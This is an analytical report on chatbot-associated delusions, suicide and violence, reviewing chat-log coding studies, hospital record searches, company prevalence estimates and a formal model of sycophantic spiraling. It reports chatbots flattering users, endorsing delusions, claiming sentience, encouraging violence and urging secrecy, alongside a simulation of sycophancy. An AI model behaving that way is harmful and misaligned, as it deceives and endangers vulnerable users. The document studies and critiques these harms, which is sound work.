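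Nine logs contained invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. Six involved rituals, four involved supernatural powers, and three involved a feeling of being watched. Two people felt they had to report a discovery to the authorities, as Brooks did. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers read samples of every log and drew up 53 codes, which they cut to 28. Each code is a label for a feature of a message, and together they cover sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health and harm. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then used each message and the three before it to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A match required a score of at least 7 for most codes, and at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

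To check the labels, three people independently judged each of 560 sampled messages. The model matched their majority verdict 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers also give Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.779 - 0.489}{1 - 0.489} \approx 0.57$$

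A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human judges agreed with one another at 0.61 on a similar measure, so the model did nearly as well on a task that people also find hard.

However, the model erred mostly by applying too many codes. In 116 cases it applied a code that human annotators rejected, and in only 8 did it miss one they accepted. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, the model applied codes 49 times and the annotators 25 times. The study's percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, by an amount that differs from code to code.

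| What the message does | Written by | Average share of messages | Sampled labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises or affirms the user's views | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or the ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claims an ability the chatbot lacks | Chatbot | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies sentience | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
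| Expresses delusional thinking | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Expresses romantic interest | User | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The figure for sentience is among the most reliable, the one for delusional thinking is rougher, and the one for grand significance could be far too high. All the shares are averages of each person's rate. This prevents the two largest logs, which hold 48% of the messages, from dominating the results, but it gives a log of 125 messages the same weight as one of 121,415.

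The paper gives two figures for the overall share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic. The figure is more than 80% in the introduction, but more than 70% in the caption of the chart that the introduction cites. The lower figure is safer to quote because both statements support it. The category is also broad and includes summarizing what the user has just written, which a good therapist does too.

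The most damaging replies may be among the rarer ones. The model labeled only 2.7% of the chatbot's messages as dismissing contrary evidence. Brooks's requests for a reality check were also rare, about 50 in more than 5,000 exchanges (about 1%), yet a few honest answers to them might have ended his delusion in the first week.

### Why romantic conversations ran longer

Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. To find out what went with length, Moore and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each code:

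$$\log L_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_t + \beta_2 f_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $L_t$ is the number of messages still to come after message $t$, $c_t$ is 1 if the message carries the code and 0 otherwise, $f_t$ is how far through the conversation the message falls, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. $e^{\beta_1}$ is the ratio of the remaining length with the code to the remaining length without it. This ratio was more than 2 for messages showing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, and more than 1.5 for chatbot messages that implied sentience.

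The researchers write in their conclusion that relationship themes "promoted" long conversations. The equation cannot establish that, because it compares messages from different people and different chats. Someone who is lonely or in love may write romantic messages and stay all night, whatever the chatbot replies. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that their results are correlations. Formal models are better suited to the causal question because they can hold the user's character fixed and vary only the chatbot's agreement.

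Fifteen of the 19 participants wrote at least five romantic messages. One participant started out writing a screenplay and became attached to a character the chatbot played. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high as usual. The chatbot was at least following the user's lead, and its claims of sentience made the romance easier to believe.

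### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

The researchers counted the kinds of reply the chatbot gave within three messages of each of the 69 suicidal and 82 violent statements they had confirmed by hand. One statement can lead to several kinds of reply, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal statements | After violent statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
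| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper's introduction and chart put encouragement of violence at a third. One passage gives 17%, almost certainly by mistake, since 16.7% is the figure for *discouraging* violence. In one exchange, a user who believed a company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he bring her back first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

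The one-third figure is uncertain, because people checked the users' statements by hand but not all the replies. In the validation sample, they confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the model had marked as helping with violence. If that held for these replies, the true rate would be nearer one in ten. It may well be higher, since an ambiguous reply is more likely to be a real endorsement when it follows a real threat. They also confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages marked as discouraging violence.

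A few people account for much of this evidence. Only two participants made five or more violent statements, and only three made five or more suicidal ones. The percentages describe how a chatbot answered a handful of people in long conversations, and could have been quite different with other people. However, the difference between the two columns fits the Windsor case, where the chatbot objected to Chail's death but not to the Queen's.

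### What the sample can support

The study included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion, so it was certain to find delusional thinking. It also has no comparison group. Someone who plans a novel or a small business with ChatGPT for three months might receive just as much praise and come to no harm. Without logs from users like that, nobody can tell which of the 28 codes indicate a dangerous conversation and which describe how chatbots write to everyone.

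The study also mainly describes one product. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o and 11.8% from GPT-5. They also found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 conversations, but had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was better or worse than GPT-4o. They had no diagnoses or medical outcomes, and some logs covered only part of a person's use.

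The study is good evidence of what chatbots wrote. In nearly every log, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, and in every log it endorsed plainly false beliefs. The sentience claims can be identified without a theory about the user's illness, and a developer could try to train a chatbot to stop making them, even without knowing which users are vulnerable.

### The Human Line Project's count

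The latest published total of such cases is 414. Audience Intelligence, citing a BBC investigation by Stephanie Hégerty, says the Human Line Project had gathered that many documented cases when she filed her report. In October 2025, Nolan had cited researchers' estimate of at least 17 reported cases. The difference is probably due more to how people looked for cases than to any change in how often they occur.

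Étienne Brisson, an entrepreneur from Quebec, started the project in March 2025, while his uncle was in hospital. He began collecting stories that people like Brooks were posting on Reddit, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. The total therefore depends on who hears of the project and wants to talk, and excludes people who still believe what their chatbot told them.

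The support group has 300 members, according to an AFP report in Daily Sabah. Some members are relatives, and many of the women came for help with a man in their lives, so the membership figure is not a count of cases. The project also campaigns for new policy, supports litigation, and has employed Brooks since the end of 2025. A campaigning group has less reason than a hospital to leave out doubtful stories, though that does not make the stories false.

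Milton describes Joe Alary of Toronto, who spent more than $25,000 on equipment for an AI companion. After a stay in a psychiatric ward, he refused the mood stabilizers his doctors had prescribed, because the chatbot had validated his doubts about them. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer, already had post-traumatic stress disorder when ChatGPT praised his theory of the Big Bang. He applied to be pope, and he recognized the theory as nonsense only after his wife left him. Another member joined because her husband had a psychotic break and left her, convinced that God had chosen him as a physicist.

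Most of the members had used ChatGPT. This roughly matches its popularity, since its competitors had only tens of millions of users in August 2025. Brisson told AFP that new cases were still appearing despite OpenAI's changes. AFP also reported a recent rise in cases involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In one case from the BBC investigation, Grok told a man that a van full of killers was on its way and that the chatbot was tracking them through a surveillance network. He armed himself and waited for them.

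## How often it happens: clinical records, company figures and coincidence

The Human Line Project's 414 cases come from an unknown number of chatbot users, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. That requires counting the cases in a group of known size. Hospitals can do this with patient records, and chatbot companies can do it with their logs.

### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed that more of their patients were arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues then searched the center's records and published their results in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the search covered 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classed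 28 of them, or about one in 7,700, as having AI psychosis.

In the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues describe searching records for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarding records unrelated to artificial intelligence and patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. This left 73 patients with a median age of 32, according to *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the published paper. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into groups.

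| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis (chatbot use made the symptoms worse) | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

Twenty-eight of the patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it. This suggests that AI can become part of a delusion without chatbot use, much as radio and television did for earlier patients. A doctor whose patient believes that ChatGPT is controlling him therefore can't conclude from that belief alone that the patient has used it. The evidence is imperfect, though, because some of the 28 may have used chatbots without anyone recording it.

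The raters also classified the chatbot's role, using the same four categories as Torous's scheme. In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis (64%), they called it an amplifier, meaning it made existing symptoms worse. It was the object of the delusion in six cases, a catalyst for new symptoms in three and a co-author in one.

Most of these patients were in their first episode, but they could already have had symptoms for a chatbot to worsen, because a first episode often builds up for weeks or months before anyone diagnoses it. Even if all three catalyst cases were first episodes, there were at least 14 other first-episode patients for whom the raters did not attribute the onset of symptoms to the chatbot. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. On this view, the illness draws people to the chatbot, which then makes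 the illness worse.

Early psychosis may well make people more vulnerable to chatbots, but the 61% figure has other possible explanations. The patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, and young people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be having a first episode. Doctors may also question newly ill patients more thoroughly, making them more likely to hear about a chatbot. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 28 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 76%.

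Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers noted that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. But ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million in late 2023 to 800 million in late 2025, and more users would mean more cases even if the model had stayed the same. The keyword "ChatGPT" matched the records of only 15 of the 28 patients.

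The 0.013% is a share of all patients who came for depression, anxiety or any other mental health problem, many of whom never used a chatbot, so it is not the risk of using one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. If a quarter of the Vanderbilt patients had done so, the rate among those users would be about one in 1,900.

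It would be just as wrong to divide the 28 patients by the 45 with psychosis and documented chatbot use and conclude that 62% of such users get worse. Doctors have more reason to record that ChatGPT called a patient a prophet than that it gave him a recipe, so harmful use is more likely to be documented.

### What a search of medical notes can miss

In an earlier, similar review, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that they looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, which they got by asking ChatGPT how people misspell its name.

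The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all the notes, discussed their disagreements and identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences. Eleven had worse delusions. Six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five had used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few had worse mania or used chatbots compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder.

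The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total. For delusions alone, the rate is 0.02%, or about one in 4,900. That is not far from Vanderbilt's one in 7,700, given how much the search terms and definitions differed. At either rate, a psychiatrist with 500 patients would probably not see a case, which could explain why the wave of patients that Torous expected never arrived.

Both reviews probably missed most of the cases among their patients. A case appears in the results only if the patient mentions the chatbot and a doctor records it using a word on the researchers' list. If patients mention it half the time, doctors note half of those mentions and the search catches 80% of the notes, the researchers would find only one case in five. These percentages are invented, but Petrova reports that doctors in the Danish system do not routinely ask about chatbots. The Danish list also left out the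 names of other products, so a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika would not have matched.

A clinical note can also mention a chatbot but omit the important details of the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that some patients disclose the use but not what they wrote. Their doctor may record "uses ChatGPT" without learning, for example, that the conversations are about a secret mission.

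Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, and he is probably right that many others went unrecorded. But harmless and helpful use also goes unrecorded, so this doesn't show that harm is more common relative to benefit than it is in the notes. Aarhus University's *New research* adds that notes describing potential harm became clearly more common over time, although that would also happen if more patients used chatbots or more doctors had read about the problem.

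Some of the 38 may not be cases of harm. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, a preprint, describes a search for reports "compatible with" such consequences. A patient who asked a chatbot about self-injury and got a refusal could meet that standard.

Neither search could find people who never became psychiatric patients. Gavalas had no known history of mental illness, and Wongbandue's problem resulted from a stroke. Both searches also defined cases by symptoms rather than actions, so many of the patients they counted may have done nothing drastic.

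### What a single case can show

Counts of this kind contain a line or two about each patient, while a case report can follow one patient from the first message to recovery and sometimes includes the chat.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the woman who relapsed after returning to her chatbot. She was 26, worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She took an antidepressant, and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

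ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that nobody could download a full consciousness. But it also listed online traces of him and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

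By the time she relapsed three months later, she had also restarted the stimulant and slept badly while traveling. Lack of sleep, the stimulant and the chatbot were therefore all present in both episodes, and lack of sleep and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis without a chatbot. By then she had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

A Danish case that psychiatrists reported in August 2026 has fewer complicating factors. A man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness was using ChatGPT for his master's thesis. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment, and the response impressed him. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs and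 urged him to hide them from people who would not understand.

He contacted politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. His family took him to a hospital. He did not use drugs, his blood tests were normal and his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, so the suspected causes in the American case were absent. He never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, and seven months after leaving the hospital he was well and had a full-time job.

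The patient had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody asked him more about it. Its part in his illness became clear only about six months after he went home, when he read a newspaper article about chatbot delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the whole chat log and changed the diagnosis to a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. A keyword search of his hospital notes might have found only one passing mention of ChatGPT.

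The man is certain that none of this would have happened without ChatGPT, and the psychiatrists who reported the case agree, though they concede that they cannot know. Their confidence seems too high. Bipolar disorder often begins in the twenties, so the lack of an earlier manic episode does not show that ChatGPT caused this one. He was also under great strain, because both his parents had recently become ill and another close relative was dying. His symptoms eased in the hospital even though he kept writing to ChatGPT, but he later said that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. One of the report's authors also led the Danish records review, so the report and the review are not fully independent.

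Still, a single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. This man's case is evidence against the claim that these delusions develop only in people with a known psychiatric history. A chat log can also show which belief appeared first and how the chatbot replied when the user had doubts, details that neither hospital search could recover from a doctor's summary. But a case report can't show how common such an illness is, or how many people upload a diary to a chatbot, enjoy its flattery and don't become ill.

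In other cases, the main cause seems to be something other than the chatbot. Shah and Morrin, in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose psychosis followed heavy drug use. They did not consider the chatbot its primary cause, but thought it had affected his behavior and his engagement with treatment. A chatbot that had no part in starting an illness may still influence what the patient does, including whether they accept help.

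### What the companies counted

OpenAI can look for warning signs in far more people than any hospital sees. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, among people who used ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap between the groups.

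To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had clinicians review them and used automated tools to search for matches. Because the signs are rare, small errors in the tools can have a large effect. If $p$ is the true share of users with a sign, $s$ the share of those users that the tool detects, and $f$ the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then the share it reports is

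$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose the true share is 0.02%, and the tool detects 90% of those users but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would report 0.068%, and about three-quarters of the users it flagged would be false positives. If the true share were 0.2%, a tool with no false positives that detected only 35% of real cases would report 0.07%. Two true rates that differ tenfold can therefore produce nearly the same published number. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives and that its estimates may change materially, but its post does not give the tool's detection rate or false positive rate.

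The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT makes anyone ill. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. At that rate, more than two million of 800 million people would have it, and most of them would show no sign of it to ChatGPT in a given week. The 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate could all have been ill already.

The post also reports that clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o when the subject was psychosis or similar problems, and 52% fewer when it was suicide. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on what counted as a good reply. Better replies may protect people, but these tests graded text and did not track what happened to users. In May 2026 OpenAI described a further change meant to help ChatGPT recognize a risk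 that emerges gradually, since the signals can be subtle and spread over many messages. A counting tool can easily miss such signals too.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what it calls disempowerment (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). This means a user ends up holding false beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their values. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

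| What the tool looked for | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users in a week | 0.07% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users in a week | 0.15% |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it | Claude conversations | 0.048% |
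| Signs that the user had taken an action out of line with the user's own values | Claude conversations | 0.018% |

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are similar only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users based on what they wrote, while Anthropic counted conversations based on what the chatbot's replies might do. Someone who has 30 conversations a week has 30 chances to appear in Anthropic's figure but only one in OpenAI's.

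The 0.048% is about 720 conversations. In the summaries, some users had ended relationships, moved, filed documents or confronted people they took for conspirators, and most of them still held the beliefs that had led them to act. The 0.018%, about 270 conversations, includes people who immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Everyday drastic acts like these rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

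Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of such outcomes are probably higher, because people seldom return to a chat to report how things turned out. That is reasonable, but other errors may inflate the measured rates. A single conversation often can't show whether the user already held the belief before the chat. And although the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, one level separates validating a questionable belief from confirming a delusion.

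The study's more detailed findings fit the clinical ones. Claude distorted users' views of reality mostly by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely by outright invention. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that a company can't find the problem by looking for complaints.

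### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

A rough calculation shows how many users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The WHO estimated about nine suicides per 100,000 people worldwide in 2021. With the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT, the expected number is

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 72{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

or about 1,400 a week. The real figure could be some way above or below this, since ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, sex and country.

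Some of these people would have told ChatGPT how they felt. If only one in 20 did, 3,600 people a year would die and leave behind a conversation about suicide. If one in 10 of those conversations contained a reply that encouraged the person, 360 families a year would find such a reply, even if none of the replies had changed anything. One in 10 is about the rate that Moore and colleagues found after suicidal statements, in the logs of people who reported harm. Lawsuits and news stories draw on these families, so even a list of hundreds of such deaths can't prove that chatbots cause suicide.

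A 2019 review in *The Lancet Public Health* estimated that about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a new psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 200,000 ChatGPT users would have a first case each year even if ChatGPT contributed to none of them.

A death may follow a chatbot conversation by coincidence, but coincidence is a much weaker explanation for an act as specific as Wongbandue's trip to an address the chatbot had given him. In his case, the message containing the address is better evidence of a connection than any statistic.

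A real effect could also go unnoticed in these numbers. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among ChatGPT's users by 3%, about 2,160 more people would die each year. National statistics might not reveal the increase. The American suicide rate varied by similar amounts before ChatGPT existed, falling by about 5% between 2018 and 2020 and rising by about 4% in 2021, and death certificates do not record what someone typed to a chatbot.

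Comparing users with non-users would be better, but a small effect requires an enormous study. With two groups of equal size, the total number of deaths needed for an 80% chance of detecting a risk ratio of $R$, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$D = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln R)^2}$$

To detect a 3% increase in risk ($R = 1.03$), researchers would need to record about 36,000 deaths, which would mean following some 400 million people for a year. To detect a doubling, they would need only about 65 deaths, among half a million people. Either study would also have to account for the likelihood that lonely or distressed people use chatbots more.

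A small average increase can also include a large effect on a few people. If 1% of users became four times as likely to kill themselves and nobody else's risk changed, the overall rate would rise by just 3%. Within that 1%, the chatbot would have caused three in every four deaths, more than enough to meet a civil court's but-for test. The lack of a visible rise in suicides therefore doesn't refute a family's claim that a chatbot caused the death of a relative who was among the heaviest and most vulnerable users. It is evidence against the claim that chatbots have doubled the risk for users in general, since tens of thousands of extra deaths a year would be hard to miss.

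### People who say a chatbot helped

Chatbots' overall effect would also include any deaths they prevented. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and published the results in 2024. Thirty of them, or 3%, reported that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. They volunteered this in answers to open questions, so the researchers had not prompted it, but others with the same experience may not have mentioned it.

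Everyone surveyed had been using the app for at least a month, so 30 people in a sample of about a thousand is less remarkable than it looks. Students who disliked the app or felt worse had more reason to leave, and anyone who had died could not answer. The survey had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use the app. Most people who think about suicide do not go on to attempt it, and those 30 students could not know what they would otherwise have done, just as the Belgian widow could not know that her husband would have lived. The survey took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and its results may not carry over to a general assistant that people use for hours at a time.

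The Danish notes also record benefits. Petrova reports that 32 of the 126 patients had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and another 20 had used them for practical tasks. Although 32 is close to the 38 patients with potential harm, the benefits don't offset the harms, because a serious delusion matters much more than a less lonely evening.

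The evidence for programs built for therapy is stronger. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites evaluations suggesting that two of them, Woebot and Wysa, may ease depression and anxiety. But Woebot relied largely on replies that people had written in advance, so it could not go along with a user's belief in an invented conspiracy the way Gemini did with Gavalas. The evaluations also measured symptoms, and a lower score on a depression questionnaire does not show that a death was prevented.

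If chatbots prevented 5% of the suicides expected among ChatGPT's users and caused additional suicides equal to 3% of the expected number, there would be about 1,400 fewer deaths a year. A study of total suicides would correctly show a small benefit, even though chatbots had caused more than 2,000 deaths a year.

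## How an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a false belief

A formal model can isolate the effect of a chatbot's agreement, which counts and case reports can't. The model simulates the same user with increasingly agreeable chatbots and measures how often the user becomes convinced of something false.

### A conversation in four steps

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built such a model. The user can't decide between two hypotheses, for instance that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous. In the model they are safe. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

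1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question, such as two of the day's headlines.
3. The chatbot reports a headline to her.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in light of evidence, and the next round begins.

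The **sycophancy rate** is the chance that the chatbot flatters the user in a given round. When it does, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a headline. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50% to 70% for leading models as a rough guide. They call a conversation a **catastrophic delusional spiral** if the user becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. A user that confident might cancel a vaccination.

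In their simulations, a headline is alarming with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. After an alarming headline, the user's new odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{alarming})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{alarming})} = \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{3/5}{2/5}$$

Each alarming headline therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds and sees 11 more alarming headlines than reassuring ones is 98.9% sure that vaccines are dangerous. One more alarming headline raises her odds to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which is over the threshold.

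In a world where vaccines are safe, most headlines about them are reassuring, so an impartial source would rarely lead a user to believe they are dangerous. A flattering source chooses headlines partly to match the opinion she has stated, and those headlines make her more likely to state it again.

The chatbot isn't trying to persuade the user. It has no position on vaccines and doesn't plan beyond the current reply, so if she says in the next round that vaccines are safe, it supports that instead.

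### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 points. Almost no users spiraled with an impartial chatbot, since only an unlucky run of alarming headlines could cause it. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, half the users spiraled, while the other half became just as certain of the truth from equally worthless evidence. Even at a rate of 10%, significantly more users spiraled than with an impartial chatbot.

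Under the model's rules, about three-quarters of users end up convinced of the opinion they stated first, so the paper overstates slightly when it attributes the even split to that opinion. After one round of agreement, a user is only 60% sure, so she has a 40% chance of stating the opposite opinion next.

A chatbot that invents headlines to agree with the user is also inaccurate, so Chandra and colleagues tested a version that made claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic version at every rate above zero, which shows that the agreement did harm beyond that of the false information.

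They then tried a chatbot that could report only true headlines but could choose which one. If vaccines are safe, each headline has a 40% chance of being alarming, so the chance that at least one of two is alarming is $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%. In most rounds, a chatbot that flatters a user who believes vaccines are dangerous can therefore find a true headline that supports this false belief.

| Chatbot | Chance of an alarming headline after the user says "dangerous" | Chance after she says "safe" | Users who end up 99% sure of the falsehood |
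|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Always flatters, but only with true headlines | 64% | 16% | About 15% |
| Always flatters, and may invent headlines | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the model's rules for a conversation with no time limit, rather than simulated. In both the calculation and the simulations, a ban on falsehoods helps a good deal but does not solve the problem. If a company makes its chatbot cite real sources, the chatbot could still pick the ones a user wants to see.

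### A user who knows about flattery

So far, the modeled user has assumed the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also modeled a user who knows exactly how the chatbot might flatter her, but not how often it does. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then estimates the true rate from how closely the replies follow her own statements.

This user did much better. When the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she noticed, discounted what it reported, and her confidence stayed near 50%. Moderate flattery was harder to spot, and a chatbot that flattered her 10% to 50% of the time still produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one. She did worse with a flattering chatbot that reported only true headlines than with one that invented them, probably because the truthful one sometimes had to contradict her, which made it look impartial.

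The absolute risk is small, though, for a user who knows the rules and reasons perfectly. When she is 99% sure of something, she is right at least 99% of the time. Averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, she becomes that sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small increases matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. They also point out that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect flattery and carried on, so a warning may help real people less than it helps this ideal user.

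*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds a third person to the simulation, who talks to the user afterward and assumes the user is a reliable source. In 120,465 simulated runs, the informed user almost never became deluded, but she passed on 85% to 95% as much "contagion" as the naive user. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but does little for the people around her.

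The word "contagion" may mislead here, because much of the measured effect could be missed learning rather than the spread of a false belief. Konigsberg measures how far the listener's belief ends up from where it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user who has learned to ignore a useless chatbot is still unsure and has little to teach the listener, whereas both would have learned the truth from an impartial chatbot.

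### How much the model explains

Chandra and colleagues treat their user as a best case, reasoning that if a perfect reasoner can spiral, ordinary people certainly can. That doesn't quite follow, because some human habits are protective, such as asking a friend, losing interest or stubbornly refusing to change one's mind. Other habits make things worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which combines another formal account with a test on people, notes that people rarely try to disprove their own ideas.

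The result also depends heavily on how strongly the user believes the falsehood at the start. Chandra and colleagues mention that a user who leans toward the truth spirals less often, but their rules imply that the chance of spiraling falls very steeply. With a chatbot that always flatters and may invent headlines, a user who starts 50% sure of the falsehood has a 50% chance of spiraling. At 40% her chance is about 26%, at 31% it is about 10%, and at 23% it is less than 3%. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that she lives in a simulation will mostly say so, and the chatbot will agree.

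The model therefore explains how a chatbot could reinforce a suspicion until it becomes a certainty. This fits the Vanderbilt records, in which raters mostly called the chatbot an amplifier. The model can't explain how a chatbot gives someone a new idea, because its simulated user has both hypotheses in mind from the start and the question never changes. In Brooks's case, the question kept changing, and many of the new ideas came from ChatGPT.

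Every headline in the model is also new evidence. But much of what sycophantic chatbots write is repeated praise, and a rational reader would not count a compliment repeated 12 times as 12 pieces of evidence. If real users do, they are making a mistake that the model does not include.

### Replies to a single message

The sycophancy rate in the model is an assumption. To find out how real chatbots behave, Elaine Shen, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might plausibly send, and published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. The messages covered five kinds of symptom, including paranoia, grandiosity and hallucinations. Each had a control message of similar length and structure with no psychotic content.

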